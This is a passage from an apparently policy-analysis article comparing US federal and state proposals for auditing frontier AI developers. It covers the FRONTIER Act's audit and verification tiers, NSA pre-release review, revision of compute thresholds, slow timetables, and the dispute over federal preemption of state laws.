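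| White House Accord | Six companies, by promise | Outside auditor or evaluator | No legal right | No legal deadline | None |
| FRONTIER Act (bill), audit | Developers with over $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years | Independent auditor hired by the company | Records, staff and systems needed for the audit | Every year | Up to $1 million per violation per day |
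| FRONTIER Act (bill), verification | Developers with over $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending over three years | Federally licensed verifier hired by the company | Unredacted records, staff and systems | Continuous, with reports at least every six months | Up to $1 million per violation per day; emergency orders |
| American AI Security Act (bill) | Developers of covered models | NSA | The model, and information on its training, tests and planned release | Before release or after major changes, for 30 to 60 days | Release generally depends on following NSA recommendations |

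### Depth, volume and revision

The FRONTIER Act's continuous verification would add the most depth, because it combines access to internal records with a duty to judge whether safeguards are adequate. The access it provides could support much of an AAL-2 audit and some of an AAL-3 audit. The Commission's powers also let it examine a company from the inside, but their effect will depend on how often it uses them and whether it has staff who can interpret what they find.

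The Illinois law will mainly increase the number of audits. It could also add some depth on internal use if auditors demand evidence and not just signed statements. California's laws could improve the quality of evaluators but won't give them access to companies. The American AI Security Act would give pre-release testing legal force and allow longer tests, but its reviews would still come too late to prevent harm from earlier internal use. The bill would also let a company go ahead if the government missed its deadline, so if the NSA were understaffed, the strict rule could end up causing only a short delay.

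An audit requirement does not guarantee that a company will fix what the auditor finds. Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil liberties group, says outside testers cannot change companies' behaviour "without a complementary suite of tools", Broadband Breakfast reports. She cites finance and aviation, where inspectors sometimes knew of a problem but had no effective remedy or did not use the one they had. A paper she co-wrote also warns that evaluators could come to serve the interests of the companies they evaluate, and that rules that are expensive to follow could protect large developers from competition.

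The FRONTIER Act has some useful provisions for keeping up with technology. The Commerce Department would have to review its requirements for safety frameworks every year, and a verifier could lose its licence for using obsolete methods. However, the act defines frontier models as those trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, and the department could raise that threshold but not lower it. If better methods cut the computing needed for a given ability by two-thirds, a model that would need 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations today could be built with 5 × 10²⁵ and fall outside the law. Congress would have to amend the act to cover it.

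The bill's timetable is also slow. If Congress passed it in March 2027, the department would have about six months to write licensing rules and might license the first verifier at the start of 2028. The largest developers would then have a year to hire one, and the first report could come as late as July 2029. If time horizons doubled every four months, they would grow 128-fold between the bill's passage and that report.

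California's agency must regularly review its criteria for evaluators, and the Commission can update the Code of Practice without amending the AI Act. Illinois relies more on its legislature. Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* explains that a state agency will recommend updates to the state's act. The agency must also identify federal rules at least as strict as the state's, so that companies can satisfy the state's rules by complying with the federal ones.

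Whether states can go further than Congress is still in dispute. The original FRONTIER Act would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on risk transparency, outside audits and incident reporting. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) describes a related draft that would also block state laws on how companies build models. That ban would last three years unless Congress renewed it. *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation* (Keith, 2026) reports that Doug Fiefia, a Republican state legislator from Utah, objected at a panel in December that "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The technology industry's representative on the panel replied that companies need one consistent national standard.

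Trahan released an outline of a different version on 19 November. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026), this version would let stricter state laws stand, but its full text is not yet public. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that it would also require audits of recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build their successors with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes by 1 December. Any bill that does not pass by early January will have to start again in the new Congress, where Democrats will control both chambers.
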